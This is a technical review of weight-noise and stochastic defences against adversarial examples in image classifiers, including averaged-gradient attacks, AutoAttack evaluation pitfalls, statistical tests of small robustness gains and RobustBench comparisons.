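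The plots show that the loss rises less when the image changes, at least for the images plotted. Any defence that makes a network more robust should have some such effect, whether or not it flattens the minimum. The plots cannot show whether the network sits at a flat minimum, because the weights stay fixed.

Lower confidence can also make the surface smoother. Halving all of a network's scores leaves every prediction the same but makes the loss vary less from point to point. If the surrogate terms act partly as label smoothing, they would flatten these plots in the same way. A test of flatness in the weights would have to vary the weights, as the AWP experiments in the first section did.

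## Keeping the noise on at prediction

A stochastic predictor draws its weights at random when it makes a prediction, so an attacker has to prepare an image before the weights are drawn. Randomized Adversarial Training, by contrast, produces a fixed network. Papers on stochastic predictors report much larger gains in robust accuracy than papers on training-only noise, but those gains are harder to interpret.

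### Parametric Noise Injection

Rakin and colleagues add noise to each weight in proportion to the spread of the weights in its layer:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i + \alpha_l\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s_l^2)$$

The noise scale in layer $l$ is $\alpha_l s_l$, where $s_l$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and $\alpha_l$ is a coefficient learned for that layer during training. Because $s_l$ grows with the weights, enlarging them can't shrink the relative noise.

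Each coefficient starts at 0.25, and gradient descent updates it along with the weights. For a given draw of the noise, the slope of the loss with respect to $\alpha_l$ is $\sum_i g_i\eta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the noisy weight. Rakin and colleagues exempt the coefficients from weight decay, which would pull them towards zero.

In ordinary training the coefficients shrink to almost nothing. In a ResNet-20 (a small network with about 270,000 weights) they ended between 0.001 and 0.009. The cause is the curvature penalty from the second section. On average, the noise in layer $l$ adds $\frac{1}{2}\alpha_l^2 s_l^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_l$ to the loss, where $H_l$ is the part of the Hessian that belongs to that layer. The slope of this penalty with respect to $\alpha_l$ is $\alpha_l s_l^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_l$, which is positive whenever the trace is. Gradient descent could lower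 the penalty by finding flatter weights, but removing the noise is easier. The resulting network classified 92.1% of clean images correctly and none under attack.

Adversarial training preserves some of the noise. The first five layers of the adversarially trained ResNet-20 ended with noise coefficients between 0.049 and 0.771, and the other 15 with 0.033 or less, so most of the noise, relative to the size of the weights, is in a few early layers.

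This worked only when the training attack also ran on the noisy network. When Rakin and colleagues built the adversarial examples against the plain weights, one noise coefficient rose to 5.856 and the others fell to 0.006 or less. Clean accuracy was 71.0% and robust accuracy 18.1%, compared with 84.9% and 45.9% when the attack included the noise. Rakin and colleagues suspect an exploding gradient. It may also be that adversarial examples built against the plain weights are weaker against noisy ones, so gradient descent can lower the loss by adding noise. Attacking the noisy network produces examples that work across a range of noise draws, which reduces this effect but may not remove it.

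### Turning the noise off

Rakin and colleagues tested each trained network twice, once with noise and once with the plain weights. Both tests used CIFAR-10 images attacked by PGD with seven steps and a limit of 8/255. The table compares both results with those of plain adversarial training. The last three rows show results for ResNet-20s with more channels in every layer.

| Network | Plain adversarial training | Noise on | Noise off |
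|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

All seven networks are more robust with the noise on than with plain adversarial training, by 4.7 points on average. When the noise is off, only ResNet-56 keeps an advantage, while the other six are less robust and the average is 3.4 points lower than with plain adversarial training.

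Most of the gain disappeared without the noise, so it comes from the noise during the test rather than from better weights found in training. This is evidence against the idea that weight noise makes a network robust by regularising it, at least with coefficients learned in this way.

The weights did change in one respect, since with the noise off, all seven networks had higher clean accuracy than with plain adversarial training, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. This looks like the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The training loss gives half its weight to clean images, which could explain the shift if the baseline trained only on adversarial images.

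Rakin and colleagues also tried adding noise to the input or to the activations (the outputs of intermediate layers). On the ResNet-20, these variants had robust accuracy between 43.3% and 43.8% with the noise on at prediction, and between 33.5% and 34.9% with it off. Weight noise had the highest robust accuracy with the noise on and the lowest with it off.

### How noise can raise robust accuracy

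Noise at prediction can help even against a perfect attack. Suppose a network's score for the correct class exceeds its highest score for any wrong class by 1 on a clean image, and the best permitted attack lowers this margin by 1.5, to −0.5. Without noise, the network is always right on the clean image and always wrong on the attacked one. If noise makes the margin vary with a standard deviation of 1, the network is right on 84% of draws of the noise for the clean image and 31% for the attacked one.

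But the same noise lowers accuracy when the attack falls just short. If the attack can only lower the margin to 0.5, the network without noise is always right, while the noisy one is right on 69% of draws. Noise therefore raises average robust accuracy under a perfect attack only if more images lie just on the wrong side of the boundary than just on the right side. Noise also helps an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If the network has a 31% chance of being right on each draw, the chance that it is right five times in a row is 0.3%.

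Noise can also raise measured robust accuracy by making PGD less effective, because the gradient changes with each noise draw and the gradient from a single draw can point in the wrong direction.

For example, raising one pixel's value might increase the loss with an average slope of 0.2 over the noise, while the slope varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, and a single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. With steps of 2 and a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the pixel's value moves up and down within 8 of the original. After many steps it is on average only 3.8 above the original, less than half the change the attacker is allowed.

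Averaging the slope over 25 draws before each step reduces its standard deviation to 0.2. The slope then has the right sign 84% of the time, and the pixel's average position rises to 7.5. The network is the same in both cases, but the attack with averaging moves the pixel about twice as far in the harmful direction.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied this remedy to randomised defences under the name expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker computes

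$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f_{w+u_j}(x'),\,y\big)$$

with $k$ independent draws $u_j$. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so $\hat g$ estimates the true gradient of the expected loss. Its random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a 2018 conference, found that seven relied on unusable gradients of some kind, and broke six completely and one partly. One of the six switched off neurons at random, and its creators had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten draws, accuracy stayed below 10%. However, neither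 of the two randomised defences they broke was combined with adversarial training, so we cannot predict from these results what happens to Parametric Noise Injection.

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, derived a condition under which a stochastic network's prediction withstands an attack that averages gradients over a finite number of random draws. Robustness rises when the average gradient is shorter and when the gradient varies more between draws, but only the shorter average gradient makes the network less sensitive on average. According to their theory, more draws strengthen the attack but can't fully remove the effect of randomness, because the network classifies the image with draws that the attacker has not seen. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues for this reason that expectation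 over transformation is a transfer attack.

### The case for Parametric Noise Injection

Rakin and colleagues knew of this problem and argued that random gradients were not the main source of their gain. They used a checklist from Athalye and colleagues, who list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with full access.
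- Attacks with no limit on the change fail to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A looser limit does not help the attacker.

Parametric Noise Injection found none of these signs in its experiments. For example, the seven-step attack did more damage than a single step, and accuracy fell to zero as the limit was loosened. The paper didn't test random sampling, but it argued that this sign doesn't apply because gradient attacks do find adversarial examples.

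Rakin and colleagues also increased the number of PGD steps to 100 on a ResNet-18, reasoning that if single-draw gradients were protecting the network, an attack with enough steps should succeed. Accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps and stayed above that of plain adversarial training.

The one-pixel example shows why this doesn't follow. With steps of fixed size, the pixel keeps wandering and its average position settles at 3.8 however long the attack runs, so accuracy would level off just as they observed. Smaller steps would help because the pixel then averages over more draws as it moves. With steps of 0.5, its average position would eventually reach 6.7, even with one draw per step.

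Two black-box tests, in which the attacker does not use the target's gradients, are also less conclusive than they look. The ZOO attack estimates each slope from the difference between outputs at two nearby inputs. It succeeded on about 58% of 200 images with weight noise and on close to 80% with plain adversarial training. But noise badly corrupts these differences. If the loss varies by 0.01 between draws and the attacker moves a pixel by 0.001 in each direction, the slope has a random error of about 7. In the transfer test, the noisy network had 75.1% accuracy on examples built on a plain adversarially trained network, and the plain network had 75.2% accuracy on examples built on the noisy one. This is modest evidence that gradients from the noisy network are still useful to an attacker.

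Rakin and colleagues did not test the most obvious attack, PGD with gradients averaged over many draws of the noise. Their tables also do not include examples built with the noise off and classified with it on. Turning the noise off would have given the attacker exact gradients of the plain network.

### Averaged attacks on noisy networks

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) later used the averaged attack in *Learn2Perturb* to compare Parametric Noise Injection with two other stochastic predictors. Their own method adds noise to the activations and learns a separate noise scale for each one. To keep the scales from shrinking, they add a reward for larger noise to the training loss and set a minimum scale. They alternate between updating the weights and updating the noise.

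The other method, *Adv-BNN* (2018), is a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The network learns these distributions by training on adversarial examples, and it averages its predictions over several random draws of the weights.

Jeddi and colleagues averaged 80 draws at every PGD step. The table shows these results next to their single-draw results for a ResNet-18, which is probably the same network.

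| Method | Single-draw PGD | PGD averaged over 80 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 43.9% | – |
| Parametric Noise Injection | 49.4% | 48.7% |
| Adv-BNN | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 53.3% |

Averaging lowers accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, and all three methods stay well above plain adversarial training. This is the best evidence that noise at prediction does more than randomise the gradient. But the attack was short, and the experiments below suggest that its length matters.

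In the same paper, Jeddi and colleagues tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Its images end up barely across the decision boundary, so a little noise often pushes them back. Parametric Noise Injection classified 66.9% of these images correctly, compared with 0% for plain adversarial training. When the attack had to push each image further past the boundary, with a score margin of 5, accuracy fell to 0.8% for Parametric Noise Injection, 16.0% for Adv-BNN and 34.8% for Learn2Perturb.

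Adv-BNN had already lost much of its apparent advantage in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (Zimmermann, 2019), which attacked the published network for 150 steps on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset. At a perturbation limit of 0.035, Adv-BNN's robust accuracy was 37.6% when the attack used one noise draw per step, but 30.3% when it averaged gradients over multiple draws. A plain adversarially trained network, whose settings Zimmermann had tuned, reached 30.6%. At a limit of 0.07, averaging reduced Adv-BNN's robust accuracy from 21.1% to 8.6%, below the plain network's 10.8%. Adv-BNN kept a higher clean accuracy, at 59.9% against 53.9%. Using the averaged attack in training as well gave 31.2% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy dropped to 53.2%.

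Some theory supports Bayesian networks. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) shows that the harmful gradients of different sampled networks cancel in the limit of infinitely wide layers and a perfect fit to the data. The averaged prediction then resists gradient-based attacks even if each sampled network is vulnerable. Zimmermann's results suggest that practical networks are far from this limit.

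*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* also tested Parametric Noise Injection with averaged gradients. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the method was about as robust as plain adversarial training for most perturbation sizes and slightly more robust for the largest. Adversarial training with noise on the activations did better than weight noise in most cases. The paper's explanation is that there are about ten times as many activations as weights and they vary more, so a network can tolerate more noise in them.

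The same analysis tested weight noise without adversarial training. A noise scale of 0.01, the value that Jin and colleagues use, barely affected clean accuracy and did not improve robustness. Raising it to 0.07 and training with the noise improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

### Larger gains and their warning signs

Some later stochastic predictors report gains of 15 to 25 points. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, add noise to the features just before the final layer. They learn its full covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so that the noise in different features can be correlated. For two classes, they prove that an attack raises the probability of an error by at most

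$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\,w^\top\Sigma\,w}}$$

where $w$ holds the final layer's weights and $\Delta$ is the most that the attack can change the score without noise. Training therefore rewards a large $w^\top\Sigma w$, which is the variance of the noise in the score.

In the margin example above, $\Delta$ is 1.5 and the noise variance is 1, so the bound on the increase in the error rate is 0.60. The actual increase is 0.53. More noise lowers the bound, but partly by making the network less accurate on clean images. As the noise grows without limit, the bound approaches zero because the network ends up guessing at random with or without an attack.

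On CIFAR-10, Eustratiadis and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 71.4% under PGD averaged over 50 draws, without any adversarial training. They concluded that it passed the checklist, based on a black-box attack that changes only a few pixels. But Square Attack, a different black-box attack that uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 49.0% at a limit of 8/255, while a version of PGD with 100 restarts, which takes much more computation, left it at 71.2%. A black-box attack lowering accuracy more than a white-box one is one of the five signs on the checklist, and here the difference was 22 points.

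Ma, Dong and Xu, in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, multiply the input of the first convolutional layer by random weights whose means and standard deviations training learns. Most of the standard deviations again shrank towards zero, so the method imposes a minimum on their sum. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show an odd pattern:

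| Attack | Without random weights | With random weights |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 56.7% | 66.5% |
| PGD-20 | 52.2% | 69.5% |
| AutoAttack | 47.7% | 73.6% |

Stronger attacks lower accuracy more when the weights are not random, as expected, but with random weights the order is reversed and a single gradient step lowers accuracy the most. The likely reason is that the attack runs all its steps against one draw of the weights, and the network then classifies the image with another. The more steps the attack takes, the more its result depends on the first draw. The main experiments don't include an attack averaged over many draws, so the gain of 26 points under AutoAttack is weak evidence of robustness.

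### Smoothing over nearby images

Two years after proposing weight-covariance alignment, the same four researchers published an attack that defeats much of it. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, argue that averaging over noise is not enough, because the loss of a noisy network remains rough as a function of the image. At each step, they sample 16 images near the current one, compute gradients for 16 noise draws on each, and follow the average of all 256. These are their results for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, which they retrained themselves:

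| Method | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric Noise Injection | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |

For Parametric Noise Injection, averaging over 16 noise draws lowered accuracy under a ten-step attack only from 50.6% to 49.1%, and smoothing over 16 nearby images instead lowered it to 48.7%. Doing both lowered it to 34.8%, so a defence can pass the standard averaged test and still fail a stronger one. The small effect of averaging alone agrees with the 80-draw result of Jeddi and colleagues.

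It is less clear that smoothing is the reason, because the combined attack uses 256 noise draws and the averaged attack only 16. Eustratiadis and colleagues separately raised the number of draws per image and the number of images to 32, and neither change matched the combined attack, but they did not try 256 draws on a single image.

If the 13.7% is right, noise at prediction has made the network much less robust than plain adversarial training would have. Jin and colleagues measured 47.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. But the experiment didn't test a plain adversarially trained network under the same attack. The retrained network also lost 18 points between 10 and 100 ordinary PGD steps, whereas Rakin and colleagues found no further decline in the original after 40 steps. On CIFAR-100, the smoothed 100-step attack left Parametric Noise Injection with 9.4% on a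 ResNet-18 and 31.3% on a WideResNet-34-10, a surprisingly large difference for a change of architecture. The retrained networks may simply be worse than the originals.

### Recent defences and noisy hardware

Averaging also works for attackers who see only a network's outputs. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) added averaging to Square Attack by querying each image up to ten times and taking the mean output. The attack then succeeded almost 80% of the time against a defence that adds noise to the input, and about 70% of the time against defences that add it to the output or the features. The paper proposes multiplying the network's scores by a random factor instead. This held up better, and a wider range of factors helped because the attacker then needed more queries to estimate the true scores. However, the scaling doesn't make adversarial examples rarer.

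Evaluations of stochastic predictors now often include averaged gradients, though the results can still be hard to interpret. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a new randomised defence, under 100-step PGD with five restarts and five draws per step. It also uses the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised networks, but examples transferred from a separate ResNet-50 did more damage. An attack with full access to the network should do at least as much damage as one prepared on another network, so AutoAttack was probably not finding the worst images. Five draws per step is also far fewer than the 80 that Jeddi and colleagues used.

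Some hardware adds its own noise. Analog chips can store weights as physical quantities, such as electrical conductances, and reading them gives a slightly different value each time. This makes the chip a stochastic predictor, and an attacker who can query it repeatedly can average out the reading noise. Writing the weights to the chip also causes errors, but these stay largely the same between predictions. An attacker who has only the digital copy of the network is therefore attacking slightly wrong weights. The attack may fail for that reason alone, even if the chip is just as vulnerable to an attack prepared on the chip itself.

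## Testing whether a gain in robustness is real

A one-point gain in robust accuracy can come from a weak attack or a lucky training run as easily as from a more robust network. Even a real gain may be unrelated to weight noise, since a new method usually changes several things at once.

### Attacking a fixed network

If the noise is off at prediction, the trained network is fixed, and the test has four steps:

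1. Choose the attack limit before training and use it for every network in the comparison.
2. Run the standard version of AutoAttack on all the test images.
3. Add attacks that don't use the network's gradients, and adversarial examples built on other networks.
4. Count an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it.

Even small differences in the limit matter. RobustBench notes that TRADES and several other CIFAR-10 entries use 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is about 0.0314. If accuracy fell evenly as the limit grew, the smaller limit would add about 0.4 points to TRADES's accuracy, a third of the gain that Jin and colleagues report over TRADES on a WideResNet.

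*AutoAttack*, the program published by Croce and Hein (2020), has fixed settings, so testers have nothing to tune. The standard version runs PGD once with the cross-entropy loss. It then targets each of nine wrong classes with a second form of PGD and with FAB, and runs Square Attack with a budget of 5,000 queries. A slower version called "plus" adds restarts.

The second form of PGD uses a loss that depends only on how the scores compare with each other. Without a target class, it is

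$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 10 makes a network more confident but leaves this loss unchanged. Cross-entropy does change, so a training method that alters confidence can shift a PGD-20 figure without making the network any more robust. That is a real possibility for Randomized Adversarial Training, whose added terms may act partly as label smoothing.

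A simple check is to divide all the network's scores by a constant and run PGD again. The predictions stay the same, so robust accuracy should too. When Croce and Hein did this to a network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel, PGD found many adversarial examples it had missed before.

Unusual differences between the results of AutoAttack's four attacks also reveal problems. The table shows Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results for TRADES, adversarial interpolation training (a variant of adversarial training) and k-winners-take-all, which replaces ReLUs with a function that keeps only the largest activations in a layer.

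| | TRADES | Adversarial interpolation | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.3% | 71.4% | 40.0% |
| PGD, second loss | 53.1% | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 53.5% | 39.0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 59.4% | 66.9% | 20.4% |
| All four together | 53.1% | 36.5% | 18.5% |
| Originally reported | 56.4% | 68.7% | 52.4% |

TRADES shows the normal pattern. Accuracies under the three gradient-based attacks agree to within about two points, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy less. With adversarial interpolation, accuracy differs by 34 points depending on which of the two losses the attack uses. The cross-entropy gradient is therefore a poor guide for finding adversarial examples, and a PGD-20 figure based on it is weak evidence of robustness.

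Square Attack does the most damage to k-winners-take-all, and Athalye and colleagues list this kind of result as a sign of misleading gradients. When it occurs, even the combined figure is probably too high. RobustBench now lists this network at 7.4%, mainly because of 30 restarts of Square Attack.

Adversarial examples transferred from another network can expose failures that AutoAttack misses. One RobustBench entry adds a layer based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Its accuracy was 71.3% under AutoAttack, but 64.2% when the test also included adversarial examples built on the original network. For a network trained with weight noise, the obvious source of transferred examples is the same network trained without noise.

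A network with ordinary layers and no noise at prediction is unlikely to fail this badly. Still, AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a search procedure to build new combinations of attacks and ran them on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. For 29 of them, they found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before. Designing a good attack for a particular defence is even harder. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose creators had already tried to attack them in this way.

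### Attacking a stochastic predictor

AutoAttack has a version for stochastic predictors, called "rand". It runs only the two untargeted forms of PGD and averages 20 gradients at each step. It leaves out FAB, which, like the Carlini–Wagner attack, produces images that barely cross the decision boundary.

This version is reasonable only as a first test. AutoAttack usually stops working on an image after one misclassification, which makes sense only if the network always gives the same answer for the same input. Suppose a stochastic predictor gets an image wrong on 10% of noise draws. If the attack checks the prediction once after each of 50 steps, it has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. It then keeps the image as an adversarial example, even though the network will classify it correctly on 90% of draws.

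*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) compared attacks on a defence that transforms each image at random before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, the standard version of AutoAttack with averaged gradients left 61.1% accuracy, while ordinary PGD with averaged gradients left 33.8%. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, AutoAttack's "rand" version reduced accuracy even less than the standard version.

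The same paper describes a stronger attack that averages the network's scores over several draws before computing the loss, instead of averaging the losses. Together with momentum and a change to how gradients pass through the network, this lowered accuracy on Imagenette from 70.8% to 6.3%. Accuracy levelled off only after more than a thousand attack steps, while most robustness papers use 20 or 100.

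*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) also found AutoAttack weaker than PGD with averaged gradients against defences that add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model. The gap grew with the amount of noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traced AutoAttack's weakness to the code that selects the final image. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by classifying each candidate image 20 times and keeping the one the defence classifies correctly least often. This raised the attack's success rate by up to 10 percentage points.

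If a network uses random noise at prediction, a PGD attack on it needs to average scores or gradients over several noise draws. The tester should increase the number of draws and steps until accuracy stops falling, then measure the final accuracy with fresh draws. Black-box attacks are less informative here than for a fixed network. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that Boundary Attack, which walks along the decision boundary, fails against noisy networks because the boundary moves with each draw. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness at prediction. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, say this is because adaptive attacks often break these defences and testing them takes more care and computation.

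### Runs that isolate the noise

Strong attacks can show that one network is more robust than another, but not why. Randomized Adversarial Training, for example, attacks a network with noisy weights and also adds Taylor terms to the loss, so attributing a gain to the noise requires at least seven other training runs. The last column shows which of these runs Jin and colleagues include.

| Training run | Question it answers | In Jin and colleagues? |
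|---|---|---|
| TRADES without noise | Is there a gain at all? | Yes |
| Noise only while building adversarial examples | Does the noisy attack help by itself? | No |
| Noise in both the attack and the weight update | Does actual noise work as well as the Taylor terms? | No |
| Taylor terms with no noise | Do the terms need the noise? | No |
| AWP | Is a worst-case perturbation better? | Yes |
| Weight averaging | Does a nearly free method do as well? | Only a published figure |
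| TRADES with the same computing time | Does the extra computation explain the gain? | No |

Four runs form a square: TRADES, the noisy attack alone, the Taylor terms alone, and the full method. Let $a_{00}$, $a_{10}$, $a_{01}$ and $a_{11}$ be their robust accuracies in that order. The average effect of the noise is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\big[(a_{10}-a_{00}) + (a_{11}-a_{01})\big]$$

If this is close to zero while $a_{01}$ is well above $a_{00}$, the method is a useful regulariser that doesn't need weight noise. That outcome is quite plausible, because the formulas that replace the Taylor terms in the program contain no noise. A run of TRADES with label smoothing would be worth adding to test the simplest alternative explanation.

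For the run with equal computing time, TRADES could train for about 284 epochs in the time that training with both Taylor terms takes for 200. The extra epochs might do harm because of robust overfitting, so a wider network would probably be a fairer use of the time. TRADES should also get as much tuning as the new method, so if the new method is tested with five values of $\eta$, TRADES should be tested with five values of $1/\lambda$.

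### How large a gain chance can produce

The test images are a sample, so another 10,000 photographs would give a slightly different accuracy. For a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 0.5 points for $p = 0.5$ and $n = 10{,}000$. If two networks faced separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.7 points, and a one-point gain could easily be chance.

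In practice both networks face the same images, and most of those are easy for both or hard for both. Only the images on which they disagree matter. If $b$ is the share that only the new network classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the share that only the baseline does, the gain is $b-c$ and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 5.5\%$ and $c = 4.5\%$, the gain is one point and the standard error is 0.32 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of images. If the networks disagreed on 20% of the images instead of 10%, the standard error would be 0.45 points. Readers can't calculate $b$ and $c$ from the two accuracies alone, so a paper that claims a small gain should report them.

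A comparison of two trained networks applies only to those networks, because training the same method again with another random seed changes the starting weights, the order of the images and the noise draws, and gives a different accuracy. If accuracy varies between seeds with standard deviation $s$ and each method gets $k$ runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $s\sqrt{2/k}$. For $s = 0.4$ points and three runs each, this is 0.33 points. The 95% interval is wide, at about ±0.9 points, because so few runs give an unreliable estimate of $s$. It narrows to ±0.6 with five runs each and ±0.4 with ten.

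*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports its results more clearly, giving the mean and standard deviation over three runs for both its own method and TRADES. It finds a gain of at least 0.6 points under AutoAttack in every setting it tests.

Choosing the best of several results adds an upward bias that more test images don't remove. If five settings are equally good and their measured accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best of the five will be about 0.5 points above their average. Choosing the best checkpoint adds a similar bias, but it largely cancels if the baseline's checkpoint is chosen the same way.

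Choosing the checkpoint and settings on held-out training images, and attacking the test images only once at the end, keeps the choice from inflating the final figure. With 1,000 held-out images the standard error is 1.6 points, so the choice will sometimes be wrong.

### The reporting of Jin and colleagues

By the standards of the field, Jin and colleagues tested their method thoroughly. They used AutoAttack on four architectures and three datasets, also tested against transferred examples and the hard-label attack RayS, and published their code and training times. Excluding the ResNet-18 runs they used to choose $\eta$, they report 12 AutoAttack comparisons between a baseline and the same baseline with both Taylor terms. The terms improve robust accuracy in all 12, by just under one percentage point on average. If each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of an improvement in all 12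 would be 1 in 4,096.

So chance alone is a poor explanation, but a consistent difference in how the networks were trained or selected could produce the same result. One baseline suggests such a difference. Jin and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 60.38% for AWP on CIFAR-100, exactly the figure Croce and Hein list for the network published with AWP, so the baseline is probably that network and not a new run with the same code. Croce and Hein measured that network's robust accuracy as 28.86%, while Jin and colleagues give 28.6%. With the higher figure, the gain from both terms falls from 1.6 to 1.3 points.

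Jin and colleagues saved about 37 checkpoints in the second half of training and reported the best robust accuracies among them. The clean accuracy they reported comes from the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy. If a different checkpoint had the highest AutoAttack accuracy, the reported clean and AutoAttack accuracies come from different networks. They also don't mention using separate validation images to choose $\eta$, and TRADES had no corresponding choice.

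The AutoAttack results vary irregularly across the five values of $\eta$, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points with the first-order term and 0.7 with both terms. These figures are well above the 0.40 points that Jin and colleagues give as the limit for repeated runs, so training runs may vary more than the paper indicates.

For the ResNet-18, the text and the table give different accuracies under both AutoAttack (50.8% in the text, 50.3% in the table) and PGD-20 (55.13% in the text, 54.91% in the table). Neither of the text's figures appears anywhere in the table. They may come from another run, in which case repeating the training changed AutoAttack accuracy by half a percentage point.

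An improvement of somewhat less than a percentage point in robust accuracy is still believable, and the evidence for better clean accuracy is stronger. But four of the seven control runs are missing and a fifth is taken from another paper, so the results can't show that weight noise is responsible.

### One point on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

These are some of the robust accuracies on RobustBench as of April 2026, for the usual limit of about 8/255:

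| Network | Synthetic training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | None | 53.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | None | 56.2% |
| WideResNet-34-10, best without extra data | None | 58.0% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 57.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (first place) | 300 million | 73.7% |

The largest improvements came from more training data. Of the two WideResNet-70-16 networks, the one trained with synthetic images has 13.6 points higher robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is also higher, at 93.3% against 85.3%. Other changes in training may explain some of this, but a much smaller network trained with 20 million synthetic images also has 10 points higher robust accuracy than the large network trained without any.

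The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Huang and colleagues call training on these images arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. The diffusion model needs no real images beyond the original training set, and the classifier still usually trains with the TRADES loss. Huang and colleagues also train the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features, and report further gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is expected to level off near 90% as training scales up, partly because some attacked images no longer show their original class clearly and fool people too.

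A one-point gain is small next to these improvements. It could still be worth having if it added to them, but there is some reason to doubt that it would. Without extra data, AWP gains about three points over TRADES. Among WideResNet-28-10 networks trained on additional real images, RobustBench lists robust accuracy of 60.0% for one with AWP and 59.5% for one without it. This isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that extra data and weight perturbation both reduce robust overfitting, so each helps less when the other is already in use. Jin and colleagues trained without synthetic images, and their gain could also shrink if these were added.

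## Flat minima and what they say about robustness

Papers on weight noise often treat flat minima, where a network tolerates changes to its weights, as a route to robustness, meaning tolerance of changes to its input. Jin and colleagues, for instance, offer their landscape plots as evidence of flat minima, but those plots vary only the image. How far one kind of tolerance implies the other depends on how one measures flatness and whether one uses the clean loss or the robust loss.

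### Measuring flatness

The most direct measure of flatness is the average rise in the loss when random noise $u$ changes the weights, $\mathbb{E}_u[L(w+u)] - L(w)$. For small noise, this is about $\sigma^2/2$ times the Hessian trace, so the trace also serves as a measure. At a minimum of the loss, the worst-case rise, $\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(w+v) - L(w)$, is about $\rho^2/2$ times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction.

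These measures can give very different results. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 weights and a Hessian trace of 100, but one has curvature 0.1 in every direction, while the other has curvature 100 in a single direction and none elsewhere. Small random noise raises both losses equally on average, but a worst-case perturbation of the same size raises the second loss 1,000 times as much as the first.

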